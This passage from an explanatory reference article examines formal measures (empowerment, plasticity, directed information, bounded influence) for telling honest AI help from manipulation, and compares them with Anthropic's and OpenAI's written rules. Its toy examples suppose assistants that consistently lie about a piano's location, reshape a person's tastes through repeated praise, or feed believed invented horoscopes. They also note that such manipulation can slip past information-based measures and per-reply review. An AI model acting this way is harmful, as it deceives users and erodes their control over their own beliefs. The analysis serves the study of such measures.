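In the corridor example, two of the constraints together distinguish the conversations that the external-state measures fail to distinguish. Epistemic integrity rules out the lie, and bounded influence rules out the shift towards the library if its limits are tight enough. The true report about the missing tools and piano satisfies both constraints, because it makes the person's beliefs more accurate and doesn't change their tastes. Bounded influence would also penalize a teacher who inspired a love of books, unless the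 baseline allowed for such a teacher.

Whether an honest report meets the constraint can depend on how error is measured. Suppose the vaccine is safe and the woman reading about it is already 90% sure that it is, so her Brier error is 0.01. The assistant passes on a random news report. If 60% of reports are reassuring, as before, her error rises on average to about 0.011, which breaks the constraint even though the report is honest.

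Kanwal and Tran also suggest measures based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For this belief, such a measure is −log₂ of the probability she gives to the truth, and its average falls from 0.152 to 0.151 bits. This average can't rise for someone who updates by Bayes' rule and correctly understands how the assistant picks reports. If the constraint used the Brier score instead, it would stop the assistant from sharing honest news with some well-informed people.

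The constraint also applies at every step, so it could forbid a lesson that briefly misleads people in order to teach them, as the robot arm may have done when it exaggerated its drift.

### Counting beliefs and preferences as outcomes

The fifth constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, applies when a system is unsure what a person wants, or when those wants conflict or keep changing. The less confident the system's estimate of those wants, the more it should favour policies that preserve the person's capacity to shape their own future, including their flexibility in what they believe and value. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this constraint in either the workshop paper or the later preprint. The tests of three candidate measures below are this reference's own analysis, except for the published results on plasticity.

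The most direct candidate keeps the formula for empowerment and adds to the outcomes. Let A be the person's own actions, and let X′, B′ and Θ′ be the later world, beliefs and preferences:

E⁺ = max over p(a) of I(A; X′, B′, Θ′)

For any way of choosing actions, the mutual information splits into two parts:

I(A; X′, B′, Θ′) = I(A; X′) + I(A; B′, Θ′ | X′)

The part with X′ alone measures the person's influence on the world. The other part measures their influence on their own beliefs and preferences, beyond what the world state already reveals. This second part can't be negative, so E⁺ is never lower than ordinary empowerment.

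Suppose each of the four rooms in the corridor contains the same two books, and each book would leave the person with a different opinion. If the world state records only which room they are in, they can bring about eight distinguishable combinations of room and opinion, so E⁺ is three bits. Now suppose an assistant makes them so sure of one opinion that neither book could change it. They can then bring about only four combinations, one for each room, and E⁺ falls to two bits. Ordinary empowerment is two bits both before and after, so only the extended measure detects that the books can no longer change the person's opinion.

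But E⁺ also counts influence that nobody would call control. A chatbot could answer each of eight greetings with a different invented horoscope. If users believed the horoscopes, their choice of greeting would determine what they believed, which could add three bits to E⁺. They wouldn't know about this connection, just as a person facing four unmarked doors doesn't know where each one leads.

The measure also favours wishful thinking. Someone who would reach the correct view of the vaccine whatever they did scores zero bits for that belief, because their actions carry no information about it, while someone who could talk themselves into either view scores one bit.

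Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, discusses epistemic agency, a more demanding kind of control that people have over how they form and revise their beliefs. He connects it with the ability to step back from a belief and reflect on it. His example is Claire, who grew up in a racist environment, believes white people are superior, and then learns there is no scientific evidence for this. A manipulator could use AI to target her with propaganda.

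Without anyone intending it, AI could also make it harder for Claire to change her mind. A recommender system might surround her with people who agree with her, or she might keep seeing statistics that link skin colour to success without explaining the cause. She would still be free, in principle, to revise her belief. Coeckelbergh compares her situation to nudging, where a supermarket influences shoppers by moving products to more prominent places but doesn't forbid any choice. Channel capacity doesn't measure obstacles like these, which make a change of belief harder but still possible.

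Goal-attainment power can account for the difficulty, because it depends on how likely a person is to succeed. Its list of goals could include inner states, such as still enjoying the music room a year from now. With four rooms to enter and four tastes to keep, someone who could attain any of these eight goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If the assistant's daily praise of the library would destroy the other three tastes however hard the person tried to keep them, the person's power drops to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Someone who could have kept all four tastes but chose to concentrate on the library still has 3 bits.

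This version comes close to Ammann's idea that people should be able to determine changes in their own values. But it requires a model of how people would act if they wanted to keep or lose each taste, and someone has to choose which goals count. If holding a comforting false belief counts as a goal, an assistant that helps people believe whatever they like will score well.

### Keeping many future preferences possible

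Kanwal and Tran also warn against narrowing what a person might come to value. One simple way to express this is to reward uncertainty about the person's later preferences, H(Θ′). Suppose someone has a 90% chance of still liking the library best next year, with the other 10% split equally among the other three rooms. H(Θ′) is then about 0.63 bits. An assistant could raise it to two bits by picking a room at random each month and praising it until the person liked it best.

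This person would have no lasting interests, and the assistant's random choices would have produced each new interest. AvE's variance proxy has the same fault, since it rises when doors open at random. A score based on range would also penalise ordinary commitment, because someone who becomes a doctor or a parent usually makes some other future selves less likely and may want to do so.

Subtracting the uncertainty that remains once we know the person's actions removes the reward for random churn:

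H(Θ′) − H(Θ′ | A) = 2 − 2 = 0

But this difference is the mutual information between the person's actions and their later preferences. It therefore brings back the problems of E⁺, including credit for connections the person doesn't understand.

### Limiting the assistant's control over the person

Another approach is to measure influence in the opposite direction, from the assistant to the person, and cap it. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's plasticity as how strongly its observations influence its actions. In a conversation, each side influences the other, so ordinary mutual information can't separate the two directions. They build on a quantity called directed information:

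I(O → A) = Σᵢ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the observations so far reveal about the next action, beyond what earlier actions reveal. Abel and colleagues generalise this formula so that the observations and actions can come from different periods. When there are several possible environments, plasticity is the largest value across them.

Here, an environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations, so two agents can be each other's environment. Abel and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob playing poker, where each player observes the other's bets. The influence of Alice's bets on Bob's is both her empowerment and his plasticity. Abel and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity.

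If a person interacts only with an assistant, their plasticity is therefore the assistant's empowerment over them. An assistant that names one of four rooms at random has two bits of control over someone who always goes there. It has about 0.64 bits of control over someone who follows the suggestion 70% of the time and goes to each of the other rooms 10% of the time. Abel and colleagues also describe a variant that replaces the agent's actions with its internal state. A designer could use this variant to cap how much the assistant's messages influence b and θ.

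Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can conflict. Over the same periods of action and observation, the sum of the two can't exceed the information that the actions and observations can carry. If a person chooses one of four actions on each of ten days, the limit is 20 bits. If the assistant's influence on the person is 15 bits, the person's influence on the assistant can be at most 5 bits.

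Under this limit, a cap on the assistant's control leaves more room for the person's, but it doesn't guarantee that the person has any. Someone who ignores the assistant completely may still have no influence over it or anything else. The limit also holds only when both quantities cover the same pair of periods, and Abel and colleagues note that agents may alternate between phases of high plasticity and high empowerment. A student might spend a year learning chemistry and then run a laboratory. A tight cap on how much the teacher can change the student would prevent the lessons that make running the laboratory possible.

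### Why information flow cannot tell teaching from manipulation

Suppose every night somebody moves a piano to one of the four rooms at random. The person wants to play it and goes wherever the assistant sends them. The table compares four assistants.

| What the assistant does | Its control over the person | Information linking the piano's room to the person's | How often the person finds the piano |
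|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right room | 2 bits | 2 bits | Always |
| Always names the next room along | 2 bits | 2 bits | Never |
| Names a room at random | 2 bits | 0 bits | A quarter of the time |
| Sends them to the library every day | 0 bits | 0 bits | A quarter of the time |

The honest assistant and the one that names the next room get the same scores in both columns of bits. Mutual information measures how reliably one thing depends on another, and a consistent lie depends on the truth just as reliably as an honest answer does. To detect the lie, a measure has to compare what the person believes with where the piano is, as ℰ does.

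An assistant that sends the person to the library every day has no control by this measure, because its messages never vary and so carry no information. Abel and colleagues show that an agent has zero plasticity in any environment without randomness. This result applies to an assistant that constantly praises the library, even if the praise completely changes what the person wants. It also applies to a chatbot that always echoes the user's latest opinion, since the user's own words determine its replies.

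They suggest that a variant based on beliefs or memory would help, because an agent that has forgotten part of the past can't fully predict even a deterministic environment. But an agent with very little memory can easily predict constant praise.

The influence of the praise can be seen only by comparing it with an alternative. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person hears the praise or hears nothing, as in a small randomised trial with silence as the baseline. Those who hear the praise always go to the library, and the others are equally likely to go to any of the four rooms. The toss then carries about 0.55 bits of information about where the person goes.

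Accuracy can't settle every case either, since Ammann's Daniel and Elsa might both love jazz and have no false beliefs. One possible way to tell a teacher from a cult leader is to vary the quality of the reasons they give. If a teacher's arguments get worse, they should persuade a thoughtful pupil less, whereas flattery or social pressure may work just as well with bad arguments. But a careless listener could look like a victim of manipulation on this test. In the experiments on UK policy, people could barely tell true claims from false ones, so a persuader who used only true claims might get much the same result as one who also used false ones.

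### What developers' written rules add

Developers also describe in words how their models should influence people. The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its general-access models. It defines manipulation as influencing people's beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". It allows evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but not bribery or techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses.

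The document's standard for deception covers technically true statements and selective emphasis, so it would apply to the chatbot that picks true facts to support a user's false belief. Anthropic describes deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person hasn't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening. A learner who agreed to practise with an exaggerated drift might therefore not count as deceived by the robot arm, but the formula for epistemic integrity has no term for consent.

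Anthropic also wants Claude to protect users' independent judgement by offering balanced perspectives where relevant and being wary of promoting its own views. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Claude may still give its views and say when a claim is false.

Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about them having other good sources of support.

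OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 edition, *Model Spec* (2025), includes a commitment not to allow the use of OpenAI's models for manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes. The commitment itself doesn't explain how to recognise manipulation. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier edition, OpenAI also endorsed intellectual freedom and said it wants AI to empower people to discuss ideas and make things without needless limits. It uses "empower" in the everyday sense, not for a quantity measured in bits.

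Rules like these mostly concern how a model influences someone, while bounded influence measures how far the person's beliefs and preferences move. A reviewer can see that a lie about a locked door is deceptive without estimating θ or choosing a baseline. Slow changes are harder to catch, because if a preference drifts by 0.05 a week, every reply may be accurate, relevant and balanced enough to pass on its own. Bounded influence would add up the effects, if someone could measure them. The standard of what a person would endorse on reflection has the same problem as θ_T, because an assistant may have already influenced the person who does the reflecting.

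Written rules also matter only as far as models follow them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. It generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, though it says this approach makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. Such tests can show whether a model gives manipulative answers, but finding out whether its users' beliefs or preferences have changed requires studying the users.
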